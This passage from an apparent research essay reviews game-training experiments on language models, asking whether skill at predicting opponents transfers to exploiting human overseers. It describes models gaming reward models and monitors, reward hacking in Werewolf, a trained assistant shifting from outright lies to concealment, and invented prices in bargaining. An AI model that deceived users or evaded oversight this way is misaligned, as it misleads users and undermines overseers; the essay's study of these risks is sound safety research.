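Much of what a model learns against a zero-sum opponent concerns threats, bluffs and counterattacks. Evaluators aren't in direct conflict with the model, so it has few occasions to use this knowledge on them, which weakens transfer. But evaluators, unlike opponents, have no reason to be unpredictable, and they often try to apply written guidelines consistently. A model that could predict a player who was trying to mislead it might therefore find an evaluator comparatively easy to predict.

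Li and colleagues deliberately add an opponent to the oversight process, a monitor that reads the full record of an agent's work and looks for deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's accusation. The monitor gains from a correct accusation and loses from a false one, and every confirmed accusation reduces the agent's payoff. With a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent is honest in every equilibrium. With an imperfect verifier, the guarantee holds only if the verifier's errors are small enough that correct reports still score higher than incorrect ones. In tests with small Gemma and Qwen models, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26% more than the strongest alternative. This training is closer to human oversight than Werewolves is, because the agent practices against something that does an overseer's job. The agent might learn to be honest or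 learn which deceptions a monitor misses.

Evaluators also often act through a frozen reward model, which doesn't change while the language model trains. Like the fixed opponents in the soccer experiments, it gives the language model little reason to represent anyone. The language model also lacks a record of each evaluator's habits, which the quiz bowl agent had for its opponents. Both features weaken the transfer of a general modeling skill but make a ready-made trick more valuable. A villager who has fallen for a false accusation may be more careful the next day, but a frozen reward model that overrates a phrase will keep doing so throughout training.

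Some developers retrain the reward model on fresh answers as the policy changes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this cycle as a game in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. Let θ be the policy's settings, φ the reward model's settings after retraining, and *J* now the policy's training objective. A change in θ affects *J* in two ways:

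d*J*/dθ = ∂*J*/∂θ + (∂*J*/∂φ)(dφ/dθ).

The first term treats the reward model as fixed. The second accounts for how the policy influences the reward model's retraining, much as LOLA accounts for an opponent's next learning step. Standard RLHF omits the second term, so it trains the policy toward answers that the current reward model mistakenly scores highly, and retraining the reward model on those answers can reinforce its mistakes.

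Gauthier and colleagues added an approximation of the missing term to the training of a small Llama model. On 817 test questions, a grader model preferred the new version's answers 440 times and the standard version's 256 times, with ties on the rest. The approximation used the true preferences, which developers wouldn't normally have. A version that didn't use them won by only 242 to 201.

ShapeLLM's shaper used foresight to exploit its opponent in most games, but here foresight made the model better aligned. This is probably because the reward model was retrained on labels from a simulated evaluator whose verdicts counted as the truth. Retraining was likely to remove the reward for an overrated answer, so a farsighted policy would gain less by producing it. If the evaluators shared the reward model's mistake, retraining would not correct it, and this protection would disappear.

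The remaining difference is that people on the evaluator's side can change the model's weights. A loss in a training game changes the weights too, but the opponent doesn't choose the change. *Without specific countermeasures* describes developers who notice a deceptive answer, adjust the data or the rewards, retrain the model and test it on new opportunities to deceive. According to the essay, this should eliminate the bad behavior that people can recognize and test for. A model gets no practice in ordinary games at dealing with a player who has this power, which weakens transfer. The power also gives a model with goals of its own a reason to use whatever skill at prediction it has, including skill learned in games, because it could lose those goals if it misjudged what the developers would notice. Some frontier models already reason explicitly about what their graders want.

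## Experiments on whether winning requires accurate beliefs about the opponent

A few experiments have measured results and beliefs separately, and they show that a model can get better at winning while its beliefs about the opponent remain inaccurate. A rising win rate therefore doesn't by itself show that competition has taught a model to work out what other players believe, a skill that could carry over to overseers. Researchers often treat it as a sign of that skill because wins are easier to measure than beliefs.

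### Hide-and-seek against programs with known beliefs

Xie and colleagues had language models play hide-and-seek with two hiding places. This game is equivalent to matching pennies, since the seeker wins a point from the hider when their choices match and loses one when they don't. A match lasts 50 rounds, and most results are averages over 20 matches.

Three of the opponents were programs that reason about the other player to different depths. The level-0 program learns how often the model picks each place. The level-1 program allows for the model being a level-0 learner that tracks the program's choices, and the level-2 program allows for it being a level-1 learner as well. Three simpler programs served as controls. One, win-stay/lose-shift, repeats its last choice if it won and switches if it lost.

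The reasoning programs store their beliefs as numbers. Before each round, the researchers could look up *b*, the probability that the opponent assigns to the model picking a particular place, and *q*, the probability that the opponent will pick that place itself. This let them separately score the model's payoff, its forecast of *q*, and its report of *b*. They scored forecasts and reports by average squared error, and compared this with the error from always answering 50%.

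Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, another small Alibaba model, on 9,600 decisions from recorded matches, each labeled with the choice that would have won the round. The model therefore learned from examples rather than by competing. In separate runs, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct predictions of the opponent's recorded move and correct replies to it. The table shows the average payoff per match, where winning every round would earn 50.

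| Training | Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level-2 program | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| Fine-tuning on winning choices | Level-2 program | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on winning choices | GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | −14.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Level-2 program | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | Win-stay/lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

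Fine-tuning raised the model's score against the level-2 program by about 16 points as seeker and 13 as hider. But both final scores are close to zero, the average for a player who flips a coin. Before training, the model won only about 36% of its rounds, so the program was evidently predicting its choices. The model may have made much of its gain by becoming less predictable, which requires no knowledge of the opponent.

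Reinforcement learning produced a large win only against win-stay/lose-shift, a program that chooses its next move from the previous round by a one-line rule. As seeker, the trained model won about 44 of 50 rounds against it. Between the 100th and 600th updates, the model's score as hider rose from 25.1 to 33.4 against this program and fell from −7.3 to −17.5 against GPT-5.4. Xie and colleagues did not test the same model just before reinforcement learning, so the final scores don't show how much that training added. Results were similar in a run that trained against a frozen copy of the model, which is closer to self-play. The model from that run scored about 27 in each role against win-stay/lose-shift, roughly zero against the level-2 program, and less than −10 against GPT-5.4.

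To measure beliefs, the researchers showed recorded histories from six matches to a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to name the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing. After the fine-tuning, the model's payoffs against the level-2 program had risen in both roles, and its squared error in forecasting the opponent's moves had fallen from 0.168 to 0.131. Always answering 50% would have given an error of only 0.052. The model's reports of the opponent's beliefs had a squared error of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for always answering 50%, which means they typically missed by about 13 percentage points rather than about 10. Always answering 50% did well here because these opponents' beliefs seldom moved far from 50%. Still, further training that included the opponents' true beliefs as targets only reduced the model's error to about 0.015.

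In one short reinforcement learning run, the model's average payoff as seeker improved from −13.7 to −4.3, while the share of opponent moves it predicted correctly fell from 70% to 60%. These figures come from only six matches per role, and the model's payoff as hider got worse.

### How a worse forecast can earn more

This is largely because there are only two places to choose from. Suppose the model is the seeker and the opponent has a 70% chance of hiding on the left. The model will pick left if it forecasts any chance above 50%, just as it would with the correct forecast, and will pick right only if its forecast is below 50%.

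| Forecast for left | Squared error | Seeker's best reply | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.044 | Right | −0.4 |
| 50% | 0.040 | Either | 0 if chosen at random |
| 51% | 0.036 | Left | 0.4 |
| 99% | 0.084 | Left | 0.4 |

A player who forecasts 99% has about twice the error of one who always forecasts 50%, but still earns the maximum possible. A forecast of 49% is much closer to the truth than 99% but loses money. A crude rule such as "go where the opponent has gone most often" would also pick left and earn the same 0.4 as a player who had reconstructed the opponent's whole chain of reasoning.

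*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation in a different game. Models played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own past choices would shape the employee's expectations. In one condition, models were prompted to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

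| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

All three models gained a similar amount, although only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked in about 99% of rounds, which an employer can easily exploit. It shirked in about 60% when it had to predict first. Making predictions seems to have helped by breaking a habit that was losing points, even though the predictions themselves were useless on average.

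Sohail and colleagues also found a case where higher scores went with more accurate beliefs. GPT-5 scored higher than people at rock, paper, scissors against programs of three depths, and it was the only player whose scores rose as the programs became more sophisticated. Its choices also fitted a more accurate belief about the opponent's depth than people's choices did. However, the GPT-5 runs that adapted correctly more often didn't score significantly higher than the others. The researchers inferred these beliefs by fitting mathematical models to the choices, so the beliefs are not a separate measurement, unlike *b* in hide-and-seek. GPT-5 also had an advantage over people because it could read a record of the last ten rounds, which they had to remember.

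### Using a belief and inferring one

A model may fail to exploit an opponent's beliefs because it can't work them out or because it doesn't know how to use them. Xie and colleagues distinguished these causes by supplying the beliefs. They gave GPT-5.4 the histories of six matches, covering 54 decisions, along with a figure for the opponent's current belief. GPT-5.4 made the best choice in 36 decisions (66.7%) when the figure was its own estimate, and in 52 (96.3%) when it was the true belief. Beliefs taken from unrelated matches led to worse choices than the true ones, so it mattered whether the figure was correct, as well as whether the prompt included one.

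Using the opponent's belief to choose a move takes very little reasoning. If the opponent is the seeker and expects the model to go left, the opponent will probably go left, so the model should go right. Inferring the belief is much harder, because the model has to reconstruct how each past round changed the opponent's estimates. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact rules, it could do the arithmetic, and its forecasts were nearly perfect for 52 of 54 decisions. Without the rules, its reports of the opponent's belief had an error of 0.027, higher than the 0.013 from always answering 50%.

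The histories did contain usable information. A separate predictor trained on other matches forecast the opponent's moves from the same histories with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, though the predictor had the advantage of being trained on this exact task.

Training can also somewhat improve inference about the opponent. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast *q* from prompts that described the opponent's type and settings. Its error was 0.012 with that description and 0.052 without it. They then trained two versions further, one with the description removed from half the examples and one with it kept in all of them. On histories without a description, the first version had about a third less error than the second, although it did worse against the level-0 program. This fits Weis and colleagues' earlier finding that agents learned to infer whom they were facing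 only when they weren't told.

A model may have inferred more than its answers show. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple statistical predictors, on three open models to recover hidden facts about a game from a model's activations just before it chose an action. In four of five tests, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answer to the same question. Xie and colleagues relied on written numbers or the probabilities of output tokens, so their results don't rule out that Qwen's network contained a better estimate of the opponent's beliefs than its outputs showed.

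But the models in this experiment often failed to act on the information. In repeated two-action games, playing the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, this strategy would have captured 96% of the available improvement. One cause was a bias toward whichever action was labeled "A". Riemer and colleagues found the same gap when Llama-2 predicted its opponent's repeated move and then failed to counter it.

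Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, but this did not consistently raise payoffs. GPT-5.4, however, clearly benefited from being given a belief. Capability may explain the difference. GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap between belief and action in two-action games, but not in three-action games. If stronger models are closing this gap, inference about another player becomes the main remaining obstacle to exploiting that player.

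Overseers often state their beliefs, so a model doesn't have to infer them. For example, a user may write "I'm fairly sure the contract allows this", or a developer may put the rating guidelines in the prompt. A model that is good at using beliefs but poor at inferring them would be most able to exploit people who have told it what they think. Hide-and-seek supports this only indirectly, because the model was given the belief as an exact probability and was explicitly told to win.

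### Games where the belief decides the result

Some games directly reward accurate beliefs about an opponent. In the hidden-role game Avalon, good players try to complete missions that evil players try to sabotage, and a good player called Merlin knows who is evil. Even if the missions succeed, an evil player called the Assassin can still win the game by naming Merlin. Zhang and colleagues trained a model in four Avalon roles, rewarding it only for whether its side won. The model improved clearly and steadily only as the Assassin. In that role, it learned to write very little during the missions and votes and save its effort for the final guess.

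In the other roles, winning also depends on teammates, votes and persuasion, so the final result gives little information about whether the player's beliefs were right. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by rewarding correct beliefs directly. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to identify each player's side from a transcript, its accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. In a version of Werewolf, the same kind of training helped most late in the game, when there was more evidence to combine. A developer who rewards wins may therefore get less social skill than one who rewards correct inferences about other players, even if those inferences aren't intended for competition.

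Trying to persuade other players can backfire without sound beliefs about them. Zhang and colleagues tested prompts that asked players on the villagers' side in Werewolf to plan how to influence others. For Qwen3-4B, this lowered the win rate from 21% to 12%. Also asking for explicit beliefs about the hidden roles raised it to 34%. A villager who persuades the group to execute the wrong person helps the werewolves, so whether influence is useful in this game depends on what the player knows.

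But even when an explicit belief accompanies more wins, the belief may not be the cause. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a separate program that tracked who was probably a werewolf and gave each agent a summary. In 200 pairs of games, the good side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39%, yet the agents' actions matched the summaries only about 21% of the time. The good side also benefited more when only the werewolves received summaries than when only the good side did. Gao and colleagues do not determine what caused the improvement.

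Poker agents in *Readable Minds* (2026) showed a similar mismatch. Agents with a memory wrote labels for their opponents' habits and then noticeably changed their own play. But only 55.4% of the 56 labels pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance. An agent can therefore respond to an explicit model of its opponent even if that model is inaccurate.

Win rates also depend on who else is playing. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, where 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. The organizers ranked the agents by their results, not by how well they predicted each other. In Secret Mafia, a game similar to Werewolf, 50.3% of the final-stage games contained at least one error, most often an invalid move. An agent could therefore rise in the rankings by following the rules while others broke them.

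Errors were much rarer in the competition's version of Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields. One entry won 78.4% of its Blotto games with a network of 6.8 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Qwen2.5-7B. Its developers used language models to help train the network, but the network itself chose the moves and was not a language model. It might well have predicted its opponents' troop placements, but it had no general knowledge of people to use in conversation.

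### From win rates to overseers

In RLHF, too, a model can raise its approval by predicting which kind of answer raters are more likely to prefer, without estimating whether the chance is 51% or 99%. Inaccurate belief reports are therefore weak evidence that a model can't exploit its raters. A rater with a fixed habit is vulnerable in much the same way as the win-stay/lose-shift program, which lost most of its rounds to a model that only needed to learn a rule.

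A higher win rate is also weak evidence that a model will predict people better. Part of the gain may come from becoming harder to predict, which helps little with a rater who isn't trying to predict the model. The results against GPT-5.4 show how narrow the gains can be, and even those results don't involve a human opponent.

Some researchers would count successful adaptation itself as a form of theory of mind. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, warn that high scores can come from surface heuristics, but they define theory of mind by whether an agent's behavior is consistent with keeping and updating a model of others. Against a single opponent with steady habits, the difference between adapting successfully and having accurate beliefs may have no practical effect. The difference matters with overseers when two people need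 different answers, because a rule that wins over one may fail with the other. Accurate beliefs should therefore help most when raters differ in what they know, and least when they all make the same mistake.

Hide-and-seek can't measure that advantage. It is one game with two actions, several tests used only six matches, and each main training run used a single random seed. The forecasting tests used recorded histories, so the model's choices couldn't affect what the opponent did next. No people took part, and Xie and colleagues caution that the programs' stored beliefs have not been validated as stand-ins for human mental states.

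They recommend games in which simple cues look the same across opponents but a player with accurate beliefs about the opponent would choose differently from one following a rule. A version for overseers could use two groups of raters with the same taste in writing, only one of which has read the document that an answer describes. The model would see a few messages from each rater before answering and would be rewarded for the rater's approval. Misdescribing the document mainly to raters whose messages showed they hadn't read it would be evidence that the model was using the raters' beliefs. A model that had only learned a persuasive style would make the same claims to both groups.

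## Experiments with new opponents, new games and ordinary conversation

A model that has learned something general about other players should do better against new opponents, in new games, and perhaps in ordinary conversation. He and colleagues tested their Werewolves model in all three settings. Its skill at finding hidden players carried over to a new opponent, but its skill at hiding did not. In conversations as an assistant, it told fewer outright lies after the games but more partial ones.

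### A new opponent

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, three games in which a small team hides among a larger one. In Undercover, four players hold the same secret word, such as "vacuum cleaner", and two hold a related one, such as "lawn mower". Everyone describes their word without naming it, and the group votes out whoever seems to be describing something else. In Insider, the players find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, then vote on which of them knew it from the start.

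The model first imitated turns from 292 games won by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. During reinforcement learning it controlled a single player. Frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma played the other team. The researchers ran eight games from each starting position and reinforced the choices from games that ended better than the average of the eight. After 180 updates, they had the model play a whole team against either Gemma or Qwen3.8-27B, a larger Alibaba model that was not used in training. The table shows how often it won.

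| Side the model played | Opponent | No training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking the hidden players | Gemma (training opponent) | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Seeking the hidden players | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hiding | Gemma (training opponent) | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Each figure covers 360 matches, half of them in three games that the model had not trained on. Reinforcement learning improved the seekers by 16 to 17 points against either opponent. It improved the hiders by 22.5 points against Gemma but did not improve them against Qwen3.8-27B.

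Hiding is the closer parallel to exploiting an overseer, because the hider has to leave someone else with a false belief. One transcript shows how a model could learn to do this to Gemma specifically. In Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word and gives a one-word clue to it. The trained model, playing the one who didn't know the word, repeated another player's clue, "wool", and then repeated the group's accusation against an innocent player almost word for word. All five players voted for the innocent player, so she must have voted against herself. The same tactic may fail against players who make up their own minds instead of joining an accusation as readily as Gemma did.

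The seekers' gain may come more from teamwork than from reading their opponents. Because the model played every seat on its team, it could coordinate with copies of itself, which helps against any opponent. In Werewolves, the share of rounds in which the villagers voted unanimously rose from 35% after imitation to 64%. In one game, the Seer complained that two players wanted the group to target a villager named Shirley, and suggested voting for those two. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the complaint word for word, and the villagers executed a werewolf.

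A model talking to a user has no such team. But the seekers also improved in Chameleon and Spyfall, two games they hadn't trained on and in which no player has the Seer's secret knowledge. They voted for hidden players 64% of the time, compared with 47% after imitation. Some of the gain probably came from better detection, unless more players were just following one player's good guesses.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports that small trained agents exploited much more advanced models, which seems to contradict the hiders' failure. In its game Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide coins. Each round, they privately receive rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins more. They each send one message and then state how many coins they want. Both do best over time if whoever values the coins more gets them each round.

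An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, a closed OpenAI model, after about 150 updates. The agent sometimes lied about which hand beats which, and GPT-5 nano accepted the split that followed. This result comes from a single run. The researchers' main target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that they ran at low reasoning effort, and it was also cooperative enough to exploit.

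These agents trained against the same models they exploited. The hiders in the other study also beat the opponent they had trained against, so the two results agree as far as they can be compared. It is unknown how the Trust-and-Split agents would have acted toward an unfamiliar advanced model.

The type of weakness probably matters too. The same researchers paired two kinds of agent that had trained separately. One kind had played copies of itself for its own payoff and had learned to demand all the coins every time. The other had trained to maximize the two players' combined payoff. The greedy agents easily exploited the cooperative ones without having met them before, using a strategy that required no model of a partner. Many assistants may share the cooperative agents' weakness. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models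 routinely gave up contested positions after limited resistance.

A simple exploitative strategy can work on new opponents when many of them share the weakness it targets. People who trust by default might be vulnerable at first, but they can withdraw their trust. In Trust-and-Split, a fresh agent learned to cooperate when it was trained against one that answered greed with greed.

### A new game

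Besides Chameleon and Spyfall, He and colleagues held out a third game with hidden roles, Resistance. Imitation hardly raised the model's win rate against Gemma on these three games, from 38.6% to 39.7%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 54.4%. On the training games, reinforcement learning raised the win rate from 56.7% to 81.1%. Giving the untrained model a strategy guide that GPT-5 had written for each game raised its win rate on the held-out games only to 42.8%.

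Some of the improvement had little to do with predicting anyone. In Resistance, players go on missions together, and a spy can ruin a mission by secretly playing a "fail" card. The model's spies did this on 64% of their missions after imitation and on 98% after reinforcement learning, so they had mostly learned to play for their own side.

The gain also didn't last. After another 60 updates, the model won 85.6% of its training games but only 44.7% of the held-out ones. As a spy, it went back to playing the fail card 60% of the time. A caught Chameleon can still win by naming the secret word, but the model's success rate at this fell from 92% to 37%. One caught Chameleon said it needed to eat some cheese and then guessed "moo", its own earlier clue.

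A second run with the same settings reached 51.4% on the held-out games after 60 updates, then fell to 38.1% after 180, slightly below its score after imitation training. Ten runs with less data per update averaged 45.8% at a fixed stopping point. The headline figure of 54.4% is the score of the main run's best checkpoint on these same games. The method's usual gain is therefore probably closer to about six points than to fifteen.

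He and colleagues also rated the model in 17 competitive games using Elo, which is based on wins and losses against other ranked players. Reinforcement learning added 42 points, and the improvement came from games with hidden roles. Performance in bluffing games did not change significantly, although a general skill at predicting opponents should help there.

The pattern is similar in bargaining. Hua and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each of six negotiation and scheduling tasks, then tested every copy on all six. Two of the tasks, Craigslist and Marketplace, involve haggling over a single price. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle five terms of a contract, and in Calendar, an assistant arranges a meeting. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how good the outcome is for the side the model represents.

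| Trained on | Tested on | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.491 |
| Marketplace | Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.502 |
| Job Interview | Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Marketplace | Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| Calendar | Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.311 |
| Calendar | Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.167 |

Training on one price negotiation helped a lot with the other, but skill at one task often didn't improve performance on a task with a different structure, or made it worse. The transfer between the two price negotiations seems to have come from a set of bargaining habits. Before training, the Marketplace buyer revealed its budget or highest acceptable price in 62% of its opening messages. After training, it almost never did, and its average opening offer fell from 96% of its limit to 36%. A buyer can hide its limit and open low without knowing anything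 about the seller.

The transfer from Craigslist to Marketplace came mainly from imitation rather than competition. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate examples of Craigslist bargaining. A version trained only by imitation scored 0.444 on Marketplace, and reinforcement learning on Craigslist raised the score to 0.491.

Hua and colleagues also trained the model to write down what its counterpart wanted, choose an action, and predict the counterpart's reply. The model learned these steps by imitating GPT-5.2 in four of the tasks. Its average score was 0.546, compared with 0.500 for a version that imitated ordinary negotiations without the steps. Its accuracy at predicting the next action rose by about 30 percentage points, from about 54%. Across the trained versions, those that predicted actions better also negotiated better, while accuracy about the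 counterpart's preferences made little difference. This pattern fits the hide-and-seek results, where a model could win with poor estimates of the opponent's beliefs. The experiment also suggests that a developer can teach prediction by example, without competition.

Self-play has also improved play in new games, though part of the gain may be better rule-following. *SPIRAL* trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with only pretraining, on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a trading game. Across these and three unfamiliar games, its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. But an instruction-trained model without the game training won 57.6%. In a dice game called Pig, the base model won 0.2% of games, while the instruction-trained model and the game-trained models all won over 97%. A gap this large suggests that the base model was failing to play properly, and any training that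 fixed this would have looked like transfer.

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3-4B, which already follows instructions, and trained it by self-play on tic-tac-toe, the simplified poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other hints about them. The model's performance on harder, related games improved by up to 28.7%.

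They also compared self-play with training against a fixed expert. Training against the expert on tic-tac-toe alone produced a better tic-tac-toe player than self-play did, but a worse Connect Four player, which scored 20.4 when it moved first, compared with 30.7 after self-play. Training against the expert on poker alone produced a model that scored zero in all five other games, including another form of poker. He and colleagues got their best results from a fixed opponent, Gemma, although their hiders still became specialized to it. The fixed opponent perhaps worked better there because Gemma's conversation varies more than an expert's moves in a small game.

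### Reasoning problems

The strongest evidence of transfer from competitive games comes from problems that involve no opponent. The *SPIRAL* model's average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% after training on its three games, which contained no problems of this kind.

To find out what had carried over, the researchers had GPT-4.1 look for three patterns of reasoning in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions, expected-value calculation in 78% and 28%, and pattern recognition in 35% and 45%. Pattern recognition is the closest of the three to opponent modeling. Examples include noticing in poker that the other player had held a king in both earlier rounds, and noticing in mathematics that three consecutive whole numbers always add up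 to a multiple of three.

Higher scores on mathematics problems can't show that a model has become better at predicting another player, since these problems have no other player. They are a reason to be cautious about gains in negotiations and conversations, because better reasoning would also help there. To separate the effects of better reasoning from those of better prediction of other players, researchers would need a comparison with training on problems without an opponent.

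The size of the gain also depends on what the model could already do. A version of DeepSeek's R1 that had already learned to reason at length improved only from 60.4% to 61.8%. In *SPIRAL*, Qwen3-4B-Base also improved when it was trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. It reached 39.7%, a gain about half as large as the one from self-play.

Imitation accounts for even more of the improvement in *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model write new two-player games, checked that the code matched the rules, and ended up with 29 families of games. Qwen3-32B played these against itself, and Qwen3-4B-Base learned to imitate its written reasoning. This raised the smaller model's average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then added only 2.4 points. Training on the moves without the reasoning lowered the average to 28.8%,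 well below the model's starting score.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison that most game studies lack, using problems with no opponent. The same teacher solved the same amount of logic, tracking and mathematics material, and the student that learned from those solutions averaged 60.8%, 1.7 points below the student that learned from games. On Mistral-Nemo, a model from another developer, training on the problems gave a score 5.8 points higher than training on the games. The comparison covers only the imitation stage, but it suggests that models can learn most of what game records offer about reasoning from other material. With the number of examples held constant, increasing the variety of games from four families to 23 raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%.

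Yuan and colleagues came closer to measuring a social skill, because they also tested reasoning in two systems that use several copies of a model. The copies argue opposite sides of a question in one system and cooperate on an answer in the other. The table gives average scores on seven tests, with the *SPIRAL* method for comparison.

| Setting | Untrained Qwen3-4B | *SPIRAL* | *MARSHAL*, all three games |
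|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Debate between copies | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Cooperation between copies | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

The *SPIRAL* model gained most when working alone, while the *MARSHAL* model gained more when working with other agents. Training on games that include cooperation may therefore have taught it something about working with others, as well as about reasoning. The differences are only a few points, and some of the tests are short. But when the researchers classified the errors in debates on one science test, errors in dealing with the other agents, such as ignoring their input, had fallen by 11.5%, compared with about 7% for errors such as bad formatting.

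They also give an example of a model inferring another agent's intentions. In Hanabi, the model considered whether a teammate's hint meant that it should play a certain card. Later, in the cooperative system, another agent gave an answer but left out the word that ends the exchange, and the model considered whether that agent was unsure. This is one example, and the researchers don't say how often such guesses were right. The model had trained only on Hanabi, so this hint of theory of mind came from cooperative rather than competitive training.

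### Conversation

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on role-plays between two characters with conflicting goals, such as an apple grower and a shopkeeper who disagree about the price. The model played both parts, and GPT-5 scored each character on measures such as whether it reached its goal and maintained the relationship. In 100 conversations with the untrained model, the trained model scored higher on these measures. It improved even more on five others that were not part of the reward, including persuasion, empathy and willingness to compromise.

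However, GPT-5 was the judge in both training and testing, so the model may have learned what GPT-5 rates highly in a conversation. In one of the researchers' examples of good bargaining, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises a trip to a salad bar tomorrow. The role-play ends before the character has to keep the promise, so the character gives up nothing by making it. A model that learned to make such promises could win the approval of a user who had no way to hold it to them.

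Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf, where the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Because one side always wins, the model could earn reward without playing well, for example by repeating the game's instructions or mixing languages. GPT-5 had to screen every turn for this reward hacking.

Bargaining practice also taught models some dishonest habits. In Hua and colleagues' study, the model playing a Craigslist buyer mentioned market prices in 3.7% of its messages before training and 29.6% after imitating examples. The task gave it no information about other prices, so it made some of them up. Hua and colleagues count this as a flaw, but the reward depended only on the final price, so it didn't penalize false claims that got the buyer a better deal.

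He and colleagues tested honesty with AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. In one, the assistant answers questions about a product with a known zipper fault. The untrained model denied knowing of any problems, while the imitation-trained one mentioned the zipper. GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, played the human and judged the answers in 290 dialogues. A partial lie means concealing something or being evasive about it.

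| Training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| Imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Imitation and 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Imitation and 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Imitation made the model more truthful. Reinforcement learning on the games then turned many of its remaining falsehoods into partial lies, without significantly changing how often it told the truth. Its play had changed in a similar way. Between imitation and the 240th update, the share of hidden players' speeches that accused a known innocent rose from 22% to 40%, while the share that stated a known falsehood fell from 13% to 7%. He and colleagues conclude that the model came to prefer deception that the record of the game couldn't disprove.

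This is the most direct evidence so far that competitive games can change how a model treats users, since nothing in the dialogues resembled a game of Werewolves. The change could make oversight harder, because a user can check a false claim about a zipper but may never think to ask about a fault the assistant leaves out.

The model's tendencies changed, but its skill did not clearly improve. After 240 updates, it told the fewest outright falsehoods but had become much worse at playing hidden roles in unfamiliar games. Leaving things out also doesn't require predicting the user, because it works on anyone who doesn't ask. The experiments didn't include a model trained equally long on problems without an opponent, so something other than competition may have made the answers more evasive. No people took part, so the figures don't show whether a real user would have noticed the omissions.

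## Diplomacy and other games against human players

People took part in research on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centers. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their orders simultaneously. One player's units can support another player's attack, so everybody needs allies, but players can break their promises. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal through their moves. If nobody wins, the players split the score in proportion to the squares of their supply center counts, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

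A program trained only with copies of itself can fail to coordinate in Diplomacy for the same reason as the two friends choosing between opera and football. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. If two allies each attack the same territory, expecting the other's support, neither takes the territory. Copies of one program will have learned the same convention for who attacks and who supports, but a human ally may expect something else.

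### Self-play without human data

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, with no records of human games. They began with a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Over 26 games against top human players, DORA averaged 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of its games against it.

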